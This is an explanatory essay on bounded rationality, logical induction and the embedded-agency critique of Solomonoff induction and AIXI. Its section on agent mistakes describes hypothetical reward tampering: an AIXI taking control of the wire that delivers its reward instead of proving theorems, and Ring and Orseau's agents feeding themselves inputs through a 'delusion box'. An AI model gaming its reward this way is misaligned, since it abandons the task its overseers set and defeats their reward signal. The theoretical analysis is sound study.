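*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for limits on computation, which theories like AIXI leave out. An environment with a short description may still take an enormous amount of calculation to predict. AIXI's definition doesn't count this work, so it gives no value to doing it once and reusing the results. The proposed measure, work-bounded complexity, is the length of the shortest extra input that would enable a reasoner in its current state to perform a task well enough within a fixed limit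 on computation. Suppose the task is to write down a thousand binary digits of π, starting from the $10^{100}$th. A short program for π is enough if computation is unlimited, but under a realistic limit the extra input probably has to contain the digits themselves, which takes about a thousand bits. The measure complements Kolmogorov complexity, which sets no limit on computation, but it does not determine what to believe about a digit that nobody has supplied.

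### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), apply the standard of rationality to programs rather than to single actions. A perfectly rational chess player would make the best move in every position, but no program on an ordinary computer can do this within tournament time limits. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would run out of time long before it found the best move. Russell and Subramanian instead look for the program that would score best on that computer, given its speed and memory and the time limit.

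Let $C$ be a computer, $\mathcal{L}_C$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with probabilities $p(E)$. Let $V(l, C, E)$ be the value of what happens when program $l$ runs on $C$ in environment $E$. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest expected value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_C} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, C, E)$$

Perfect rationality would maximise over every conceivable way of responding to inputs, whereas this formula includes only the responses that some program on $C$ produces in time. Some program can always meet this standard, because a computer's memory can hold only finitely many programs (at most $2^{2^{26}}$ for eight megabytes), and at least one of them must have the highest expected score.

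It also accounts for thinking time, because delay lowers a program's value. Suppose a program can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the program must then give the best answer it has finished. Russell and Subramanian calculate that running all three procedures in order is worth 0.25 on average. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 2 seconds, when the first procedure finishes, and 7 seconds, when the second does, and a 30% chance that it falls later, so the average value is $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5$. The same method gives the other values in the table.

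| Program | Average value | Average value on a computer twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

No other sequence of these procedures beats the best value in either column, so the 5-second procedure is optimal on the slower computer but not on the faster one. In a simulation of a mail-sorting machine, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive speed, without extra computing resources.

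Such results are hard to obtain for anything more complicated, because a designer must specify the computer, the environments, their probabilities and the value of every outcome, and then find the best of an enormous number of programs. Russell and Subramanian prove optimality only for very simple agents, and they concede that the strict notion may be too strong to yield many general results. They therefore define a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a computer some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original computer, in all sufficiently complex environments. One such program handles unknown deadlines by running programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, much as Levin search keeps doubling its time limits. If each of those programs is optimal for its own deadline, a computer four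 times as fast makes up for the repeated work.

Bounded optimality gives odd results for the bet on the digit of π. The best program for that single bet is a trivial one that makes whichever choice pays more, and only someone who knew the digit could identify it. Assigning probabilities to different environments does not help, because the digit is the same in all of them. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, this approach moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who has the same logical uncertainty. The results are more sensible for a long series of bets on different digits, because no program has room to store all the answers. The best program might store as many as fit in its memory and otherwise take any sure payment above one half.

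Bounded optimality can replace AIXI's definition of the best agent as a standard for judging agents on a particular computer. It cannot replace the Solomonoff prior, because its formula needs the probabilities $p(E)$, which the theory does not supply. A designer could take them from a Solomonoff prior, and the two theories would then complement each other. But she would have no general way to calculate which program was best, so the combination would be more useful as a standard than as a design goal.

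### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues developed a standard for beliefs about calculations that a reasoner has not finished. They started from the betting argument for the laws of probability, which is too demanding for a bounded reasoner because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee the reasoner a loss. They therefore considered only bookmakers with limited computation, and required that none of them could win an unlimited amount from the reasoner.

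In their theory, the reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market for mathematical claims. On each day $n$, the market sets a price between zero and one dollar for a share in every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

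A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares that can use the whole history of prices. Its strategy for day $n$ must be computable in time polynomial in $n$, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Some shares never pay out, because no proof ever settles the sentence. The theory therefore values a trader's holdings in many "worlds". A world makes every sentence true or false in a way that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proven so far. Let $T_i$ be the trades of day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $D_n$ be the theorems on the list by day $n$. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

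$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ a world that agrees with } D_n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks only a limited loss and stands to gain without limit. A logical inductor is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose a market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the theorem prover first lists this sentence on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most 49.50 dollars in the first 99 days. From day 100 on, every share is worth a dollar in every world, and the trader's profit on day $n$ is $n/2$ dollars. The trader exploits this market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

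Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce a logical inductor for any such theorem prover. With a single trader and a single sentence, the algorithm looks for a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. If the trader would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, there must be such a price in between, because its trades vary continuously with the price. This works even for a sentence $\chi_n$ that means "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents". If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it could profit from $\chi_n$ at any price.

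The algorithm first lists all the traders, which it can do by attaching a clock to each program to enforce a polynomial time limit. It then combines their trades into those of one large trader, including more traders each day, and sets prices that leave this combined trader with nothing to gain. It must also cap each trader's losses, because otherwise some traders' losses could cancel others' profits. With these caps, any trader that exploited the market would give the combined trader unlimited profits, which the prices prevent.

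The criterion has strong consequences, because a trader could profit from any efficiently detectable pattern that the prices ignored. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Prices can also become accurate long before the theorem prover reaches a proof. Suppose an efficient method generates a series of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ whose proofs become so long that the prover does not list $\phi_n$ until day $10^n$. The price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ still approaches one dollar as $n$ grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas to start trusting the rest.

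Logical inductors also set sensible prices for claims about the digits of π. Suppose the $n$th claim is that a particular decimal digit of π is 7, and the positions of these digits increase so fast that no polynomial-time trader can do better than guess. The price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ then approaches 10 cents. For binary digits the corresponding price approaches 50 cents, so a sure 60 cents would eventually be worth more in the market than a bet on a far digit.

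Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they and earlier writers wanted from reasoning of this kind, and proved that logical inductors have 12 of them. One of the others is that a reasoner who eventually sees each instance of a universal law should become certain of the law. No computable method can have this property and also have beliefs that are coherent in the limit. Some attractive ideals of mathematical belief therefore fail Leike and Hutter's requirement of limit computability.

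The algorithm is impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. It uses computing resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to think about. Putnam's construction also shows that no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. The sentence $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. If a logical inductor ran in polynomial time, an efficient method could calculate that price and so determine whether $\chi_n$ is true. The market would have to learn this pattern, pricing true sentences near one dollar and false ones near zero. Those prices would contradict the definition of $\chi_n$.

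The theory also lacks useful rates of convergence. For any margin of error there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but that day may be extremely late. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, adds that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a bounded reasoner needs for various tasks. If the first trillion days of prices were replaced with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite number of days. The criterion therefore does not determine what anyone should pay today for a bet on the $10^{100}$th digit of π.

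### How the market's limit compares with the Solomonoff prior

A logical inductor can also predict data. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language, each of which is true or false and none of which appears in the axioms. These symbols can stand for the bits of a data sequence. Let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that the sequence begins with the string $x$. Then there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

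$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) \ge c\, M(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

The limiting beliefs thus dominate the Solomonoff prior $M$. Their total log loss on any sequence is at most $-\log_2 c$ bits more than that of $M$, so they also learn to predict every computable sequence.

The market behaves like a generous prior in that the limiting price of a sentence stays above zero if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Suppose the price of such a sentence sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on, and never spend more than a dollar in total. Since no proof refutes the sentence, there would always be a world in which every share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would therefore grow without limit while its losses never exceeded a dollar, which is the kind of exploitation the market must rule out.

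The limiting beliefs $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ also give positive probability to some possibilities that $M$ rules out, such as the completions of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A completion consistently labels every sentence of arithmetic true or false. No program can print one, and $M$ gives probability zero to the sequences that encode them.

This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because the dominance theorem applies only to the limiting beliefs, which are not computable. The prices on any given day are computable, so anyone who uses a computable rule to choose which day's prices to use still makes forecasts that fail on some computable sequence. The limiting beliefs are limit computable, like Solomonoff's rescaled prior, so the version of Putnam's argument with a halting oracle applies to them.

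For a bounded reasoner, the advance in logical induction is that the daily prices must come to reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. Dominance in the limit is no great advance, since the rescaled prior already had it. Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty, and it complements Solomonoff induction by extending it to mathematical facts. It is most useful as a model, because it shows how beliefs about unfinished calculations can be reasonable without being coherent. It also has an advantage over the Solomonoff prior as a target, because a computable process can satisfy its criterion exactly. But it does not replace the prior as a standard for judging forecasts on finite data, because no finite record of prices can violate the logical induction criterion. Under the Solomonoff standard, finding a short program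 that prints the data can be enough to prove that a forecaster did much worse than the Solomonoff predictor.

### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not make decisions. An agent might use its prices to choose the action with the highest expected reward, but Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails because it is hard to assess what would happen if the agent acted differently. Their theory applies to an agent that makes an endless series of choices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's hypotheses are competing rules for choosing, such as all the rules a computer can run within a certain time limit. Each rule recommends an option and gives the reward to expect from it.

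A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent does in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. This requires the agent to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the total reward from these tests must fall ever further below the total predicted.

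Suppose the agent can choose in round $t$ between a sure payment $x_t$ and a bet that pays the value of the $2^t$th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always matches the promise, so no test can discredit the hypothesis, and from some round on the agent's estimates must be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so tests cannot discredit this hypothesis either. The same is true for a promise of 0.499, and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half, and its rewards must on average be at least as high as its estimates. The agent can achieve this only by taking the bet when $x_t$ is below one half and the payment when it is above, in all but a vanishing fraction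 of rounds.

An auction can produce such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid for the right to decide. Each bids the reward it promises, or less if it cannot afford that much. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward that follows, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as $1/(t i^2)$ for the $i$th hypothesis in round $t$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it always gets another chance, but the total paid out per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run. If each hypothesis needs at most on the order of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the agent needs more steps only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent cannot stay within the hypotheses' own limit.

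The theory also applies when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and both payoffs, and would then prefer the option it was not going to choose, which is a contradiction. Reflective oracles avoid such contradictions by randomising, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require randomising. Their agent learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it. If regret counts what the second option would have paid, it still grows by 0.5 per round, as it does for any agent whose choices the environment can predict. A regret bound like the one that supports Solomonoff induction is therefore impossible here.

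For repeated decisions, this theory can replace AIXI as a target, because a bounded agent can meet its conditions exactly. Its standard is weaker than AIXI's, since the agent considers only the reward of the current round and never plans ahead. Like a logical inductor, the agent may also behave badly for any finite length of time. Oesterheld and colleagues believe that a much stronger theory is impossible. They think no theory can determine how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on an unproven claim such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A rational agent must learn to bet evenly on the distant binary digits of π, but it need not do so from the start.

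## In what sense does the predictor stand outside the world it predicts?

A machine with unlimited computing power could run Solomonoff induction exactly, which would answer the objection from incomputability but not the one from Cartesian dualism. The writer Rob Bensinger, who developed the second objection in a series of essays, calls a model of reasoning Cartesian if it treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe. Such a reasoner can perceive physical processes, and perhaps alter them, but it is not one of them. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that a mind and a body act on each other although each could exist without the other.

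In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger traces the dualism to the predictor's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that prints data for the predictor to read, so a world can affect the predictor only by sending it another symbol. An agent such as AIXI can send actions back, but nothing else crosses the boundary. The world can affect people in other ways. A drug can erase a woman's memories without her noticing, and a stroke can change how she reasons. Bensinger credits the argument to Yudkowsky and concludes that Solomonoff induction is an unsuitable foundation for artificial intelligence "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". If he is right, the formula does not fully solve the problem of induction for a reasoner that is part of the world, even one with unlimited computation.

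### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he rules games out as he learns more. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

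Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the environment she is trying to understand and change, so she is smaller than it and made of the same materials. No screen or controller limits how the two affect each other. She can also change how she thinks, for better or worse. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and AIXI is their main example. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so they describe it as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world.

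*Embedded World-Models*, published online by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, continues their discussion. To model her world in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and her model of herself would then have to be as big as she is. This argument needs some qualification, because a program can contain a complete description of its own code, as programs called quines do. But calculating everything a reasoner will do takes much more than describing her. MIRI allows that someone might know the exact laws and starting state of her universe and still be unable to work out most of the consequences.

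The Solomonoff predictor can't simulate itself, because it includes only computable hypotheses and its own forecasts are incomputable. Size is not the obstacle, since the predictor includes programs of every length and has access to the output of each. MIRI accepts that a model can be useful even if nobody can run it. Its objection is that the reasoner in this model is always larger than its world, while Demski and Garrabrant want to understand how a reasoner can work inside a world larger than itself.

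### Four assumptions

Calling the predictor "outside" its world can mean any of four things, and they need not all be true or false together.

Solomonoff induction assumes, among other things, that the input channel is fixed. Under every hypothesis, the tenth thing the predictor observes is the tenth symbol that the source prints, and the alphabet never changes. A person can gain a sense, lose one, or stop observing altogether. The theory can represent such changes only as further symbols in the same sequence or, if one interprets a semimeasure's missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends, as the end of the sequence. Because the assumption is part of the definition of the prediction task, it applies to pure prediction as well as to AIXI, which also has a fixed output channel.

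Another assumption is that the world cannot alter the predictor's computation. The forecast $M(a \mid x)$ is a function of the data $x$. Heat or a cosmic ray can change what a machine prints when it calculates this function, but not the function's value. The assumption does little harm in pure prediction, because the theorems are about the function and don't apply to a machine that has broken down. AIXI, however, relies on the assumption whenever it plans. It plans as if it will choose well later, so its plans leave out any future in which a damaged version of it makes the choices.

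The theory is also usually applied to data that the forecasts do not influence. Weather forecasts do not change the weather, but a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten its customers into withdrawing their money. The regret bound holds in both cases, but it means less when the forecasts affect the data, because it compares forecasters only on the data that actually occurred. If a forecaster's warnings cause the bank to fail, a rival who predicted that the bank would survive scores badly, even though it would have survived if its customers had listened to the rival.

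The convergence theorem can also hold when the forecasts influence the data, provided that the source remains computable. Each forecast depends only on the earlier symbols, so a source that reacts to forecasts still gives each next symbol a probability based on those symbols. Suppose the source always prints the symbol that the predictor rates more probable, and that programs for endless zeros have more than half the total weight on the reference machine. The predictor then always rates zero more probable, and the source always prints zero. The forecasts completely control the data, yet the data are computable and the forecasts converge to the truth. AIXI's actions are meant to influence what it perceives, so the corresponding assumption for an agent is that nothing else about it does. Someone who read AIXI's memory and responded to its plans would violate this assumption.

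The remaining assumption is realizability, which means that the true source is in the hypothesis class. The predictor is not in the class, although the prior $M$ is. No program can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the class includes no program that simulates a machine displaying them.

The regret bound doesn't depend on realizability, which is why MIRI warns against saying that AIXI assumes a computable world. Without realizability, though, only the bound on total loss is guaranteed. The weights of the hypotheses may swing back and forth for ever, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong. Suppose a predictor starts with equal weight on two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, when the coin is in fact fair. The odds in favour of the first hypothesis are multiplied by 1.5 after each head and divided by 1.5 after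 each tail. When heads are ahead by ten, the odds are about 58 to 1. With probability 1, tails will later be ahead by ten, and the lead will keep switching. The predicted probability of heads therefore swings between nearly 0.6 and nearly 0.4 and never settles on 0.5, although the regret relative to either hypothesis never exceeds one bit.

AIXI depends more than the pure predictor does on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. MIRI describes two optimality results for AIXI's actions, and both require this assumption. If the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward, but this is little more than the definition of AIXI. A variant of AIXI that chooses its actions partly at random eventually does well in any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with access to coin flips.

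| Assumption | In pure prediction | In AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input channel | Part of the definition of the task | The same, with a fixed output channel as well |
| Computation that the world cannot alter | Needed only for the theorems to apply to a physical machine | Built into every plan |
| No influence of forecasts on data | Not needed for the regret bound; needed for convergence only when the influence makes the source incomputable | Actions may influence the data, but nothing else about the agent may |
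| True source in the hypothesis class | Needed for convergence, but not for the regret bound | Needed for both optimality results |

### A forecast that defeats itself

The objections from incomputability and dualism combine when the predictor's forecasts help determine the data. Suppose a world contains a device that can run the Solomonoff predictor, and the device is connected to the source so that the next bit is always the opposite of the one to which the predictor assigns the higher probability, or 0 if there is a tie. No program can print the resulting sequence, because the predictor eventually learns to predict any sequence that a program can print. The true source is therefore incomputable and lies outside the hypothesis class, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

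The regret bound still applies. Suppose the hypothesis that the source is a fair coin has weight $2^{-10}$. After $n$ symbols, the coin hypothesis has lost $n$ bits, so the predictor has lost at most $n + 10$. But the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol, so its losses beyond that total at most 10 bits over all time. It loses at least 1.32 bits whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.4 or less, so this can happen at most 31 times. Its forecasts approach one half, and it ends up treating the source as a fair coin, even though the source is deterministic. A bystander who could see the forecasts would predict every symbol correctly by betting against them.

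Showing the predictor which bit it currently favours wouldn't help. The predictor would soon learn that the opposite bit always follows, and revise its forecast. If the source reacts to the revised forecast, that forecast will be wrong too.

MIRI gives a similar example without computers. A cartographer wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Even if she knows everything about the builders and has unlimited time to think, no map she can draw will be accurate.

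Putnam constructed the sequence that defeats a given predictor, and connecting the predictor to the source gives that sequence a physical cause. This answers the objection that nature has no reason to produce that particular sequence, since an opponent who can read the predictor does have one. If the predictor is an ordinary program, anyone with two computers can build the arrangement, and the source is then computable, but this predictor still can't learn it. A more powerful predictor does no better, because the source then includes that more powerful predictor. MIRI distinguishes this from the usual worry about realizability. The assumption that the true source is in the class may be unrealistic in an ordinary learning problem, but it is at least consistent, whereas it may contradict itself in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player tries to outguess the other.

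A defender may reply that nature is computable, so no device in it could run the Solomonoff predictor. This reply rules out the example, but it also implies that the predictor in the convergence theorem does not exist anywhere in the world, so the theorem is about an observer outside it. If a device that runs the predictor can exist, some physical processes are incomputable, and the theorem applies only when those processes do not make the data incomputable.

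### Programs that contain the predictor's hardware

When the forecasts have no such effect on the data, the defender has a much better reply. A program can simulate an entire universe, including the computer that runs the predictor and the camera attached to it. It can then find the camera in the simulation and print the bits the camera records. Such a program is among the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor can in effect consider that it might be part of a physical world.

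It is useful to divide the program into two parts. The laws specify how the universe begins and develops, and the reading rule specifies where in the universe to find the data and how to turn physical states into zeros and ones. If the laws take $\ell_{\text{laws}}$ bits and the reading rule takes $\ell_{\text{read}}$ bits, the program's weight is

$$2^{-(\ell_{\text{laws}} + \ell_{\text{read}})}$$

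The reading rule need not be very long. The observable universe has a volume of about $3.6 \times 10^{80}$ cubic metres, so 268 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre. Another 59 bits pick out one second since the Big Bang. The rule must also describe how the camera encodes light. Its total length limits how much the predictor can lose by not knowing the rule in advance.

Bensinger wants a reasoner to have bridge hypotheses, or hypotheses about which physical states correspond to its own observations and computations. On this reply, the Solomonoff predictor already has them for its observations, because each reading rule is a bridge hypothesis inside a program. The data can also favour one rule over another. Suppose a thermometer's readings fall by one degree a day. One program uses 60 bits to describe a cooling world and 20 to describe an accurate thermometer. Another uses 45 bits for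 a world of constant temperature and 35 for a thermometer that drifts. Both programs are 80 bits long and fit the readings, so they have equal weight. If someone installs a new thermometer, the first program predicts that the readings will continue to fall from where they were, and the second predicts that they will jump back up. The next reading shows which prediction is right.

A theory with separate bridge hypotheses has to decide how heavily to penalise their complexity. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger worries that it might penalise them too much or too little compared with physical hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior avoids the decision by counting every bit equally, wherever it occurs, so a long reading rule is penalised as much as equally long physical laws. For example, a universe that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on has very short laws, and a reading rule could pick out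 the number whose binary digits are the data, but that rule would be about as long as the data. However, the equal treatment follows from how the theory measures programs, which does not establish that a bit used to find the camera should count against a hypothesis as much as a bit used to specify the laws of physics.

The division is also partly a matter of choice. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagines AIXI holding a magnifying glass in front of its camera and learning that the glass turns the image upside down. The commenter asks how a bridge hypothesis differs from this, since a retina also filters light, and nothing in a chain of filters marks where the self begins. The predictor can treat the glass as part of the laws or as part of the reading rule without changing the program's forecasts. For pure prediction this favours the defender, because the predictor never needs to know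 where the self begins. Another commenter, on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, thinks we should not even try to eliminate bridge hypotheses, because the idea of a physical layer is powerful and anyone who uses it needs some way to get from that layer to perceptions.

### How much the reply secures

One objection in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* is that if the improved kind of induction Bensinger wants is a computer program, then it is already in AIXI's hypothesis space by definition. This is correct for pure prediction, and dominance makes it precise. If a program of 10,000 bits can compute a predictor's forecasts, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on the same data is at most about 10,000 bits more, however sophisticated the other predictor's understanding of its own body. No naturalistic reasoner that a computer could run would therefore beat the Solomonoff predictor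 by more than a constant. This refutes the claim that the Solomonoff predictor cannot learn from data that depend on its hardware.

But the bound covers only data that arrive. Suppose an engineer is about to connect a second camera, and the predictor has two programs with the same laws but different reading rules. One rule uses only the old camera. The other switches to both cameras at the moment of connection, which makes its program 40 bits longer. The two rules agree on all the data so far, so the predictor favours the shorter program by about a trillion to one. When the engineer connects the camera, the predictor loses about 40 bits and then forecasts well. That loss is tolerable for a pure predictor, but an agent deciding whether to connect the camera needs the right forecast beforehand, which the bound does not guarantee. Bensinger raises a similar worry about bridge hypotheses in general.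 A set that works for one kind of brain might fail to predict what would happen if someone extended its visual cortex onto new hardware.

The difficulty is worse when the change ends the data. A predictor that stops receiving symbols also stops accumulating prediction loss, so it is never penalized for a false belief about what its destruction would involve. Bensinger's best-known example is an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

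AIXI's hypotheses also have a limitation that the pure predictor's do not. Because they take the agent's actions as given, they can represent its computer as a physical object but not as the thing that chooses the actions. Suppose one of AIXI's programs simulates the computer perfectly, including the wire that carries its commands to a robot arm. When AIXI considers an action, the program has to put that action on the simulated wire, whatever the simulated circuits would have sent. Damage to those circuits therefore makes no difference to the simulated commands that follow.

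Several commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* think that AIXI would discover the connection anyway. One imagines AIXI finding a large computer whose outputs always match its actions. AIXI might suspect that this computer is what really moves the arm, and test the idea by modifying the computer slightly so that the outputs differ at some unimportant moment. Another commenter, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, reports that Hutter thinks it will not matter in practice. On this view, AIXI will watch itself through its camera as it acts, as a person sees her hand while she writes, and will form a model of its hardware. The commenter adds that the model may not cover the part that produces and stores the actions.

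If AIXI tampers with the wire to its arm, its memory records one command and its camera shows a different movement, so it can learn that the wire matters. If it tampers with the circuits that choose the command, its memory records the altered choice as its own and the movement matches the record, so the experiment doesn't reveal the role of those circuits. AIXI could still notice that it earned less reward after tampering and learn to avoid doing so, but its hypotheses would not include the explanation that its choices come from those circuits.

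A computable agent can still stand outside the world it predicts. Bensinger points out that AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI, exceeds the limits it sets on the programs it considers, so it could not simulate all of its own reasoning, though it could learn about its camera or its power supply.

Another commenter asks whether nobody was intelligent before neuroscience, and whether no animals are. That is a good question if the objection requires a reasoner to know how its brain works. But Bensinger's objection is that there are hypotheses AIXI can't form, however much it knows. People who knew nothing about neurons could still suppose that a blow to the head would change how they thought, and they could learn this from seeing it happen to others.

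Hutter has since co-authored a paper that takes the complaint seriously, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). It describes AIXI as "decoupled" from its environment and replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", which are hypotheses that predict the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. An agent that uses these hypotheses can be uncertain about what it will do and can treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Its forecasts are guaranteed to converge to the truth if the true universe, including the agent, is among its hypotheses.

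## What mistakes does an agent make if it reasons this way?

Bensinger argues that AIXI's Cartesian assumption would produce three symptoms: AIXI cannot foresee its own death, it cares only about its inputs, and it does not recognise that changing its hardware would change its thinking. But AIXI combines a method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, with a goal, and bad behaviour can come from either. A symptom that would disappear if the agent had a different goal is not an objection to Solomonoff induction.

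### Death, inputs and hardware

Bensinger imagines someone building AIXI with unlimited computing power and rewarding it for scientific discoveries. It does science better than any human, so its makers let it design its own experiments. One of these is to drop an anvil on its own computer. On his account, AIXI considers many things it might observe after the impact, but not that its observations might end. This is an error of prediction, so a pure predictor would make it too.

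AIXI's interest in its inputs has a different source, which is a fault in the reward scheme. Suppose engineers press a button whenever AIXI proves a theorem, and the button raises the voltage on a wire that delivers the reward. While only the engineers use the wire, "the button causes reward" and "the voltage causes reward" fit the data equally well. If AIXI ever applies a voltage itself, the data will favour the voltage hypothesis, which is true. AIXI can then get more reward by controlling the wire than by proving theorems. Its forecasts are accurate throughout, and Bensinger agrees that it makes no mistake by the standard of its own preferences.

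A 2011 analysis by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau supports this diagnosis. They considered four variants of an agent based on AIXI, each with a different goal, and gave each one access to a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs. They concluded that three of the four would use the box constantly. The exception was the agent whose goal is to gain knowledge, since it would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself.

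The remaining symptom mostly concerns bounded agents, because AIXI has unlimited computation by definition, so a faster computer would not improve its choices. AIXItl could benefit from an upgrade, but it does not model its later choices as products of its hardware. Engineers could reward it for upgrading itself, but Bensinger objects that it would then learn only which upgrades please engineers.

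The essay *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, and objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter replies that it would still be AIXItl for the first step, but would then probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification. The commenter adds that any agent without detailed initial knowledge of its environment has this problem. Ignorance does cause errors in any agent, but most agents can learn from a bad first attempt, and this one may have overwritten the program that does the learning.

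| Symptom | Would a pure predictor share it? | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to foresee its own death | Yes, though no later data would count against it | The hypotheses, while the reward scheme determines how bad death is |
| Caring only about inputs | No, because it has no preferences | The reward scheme |
| Overlooking that hardware affects its choices | It has no later choices to plan for | The hypotheses about the agent's own actions |

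### Are programs that stop always longer?

Bensinger argues that adding halting programs to AIXI's hypotheses would not solve the anvil problem. A program that halts when the anvil lands needs extra bits for the instruction to halt. AIXI has never experienced a halt, so its data cannot rule out the shorter program that lacks the instruction. He makes the same objection to a special "death" symbol. Bensinger compares a Solomonoff predictor's view of death to how a person would think after a morning of implausible injuries from a toaster. However bad the injuries were, nobody would conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

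Bensinger's claim that the shortest program consistent with the data will *always* be one that continues is too strong. In Python, `print('1'*10)` prints ten ones and stops. It has 13 characters, while `while 1:print(1)`, which prints ones forever, has 16 (ignoring line breaks). So on a reference machine resembling Python, the program that stops gets more weight after ten ones. It loses this advantage as the data grow, because it must specify when to stop. For a typical seven-digit number of ones it needs 18 characters, so the claim does hold for most long runs of ones.

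A program that simulates the physical world may not need a special instruction to stop printing output. Suppose the part that finds the data in the simulated world waits for the next signal from the camera and prints it. If an anvil crushes the simulated camera, no signal comes and the program prints nothing more. One of Bensinger's commenters points out that AIXI's standard hypotheses already include programs that compute forever without further output.

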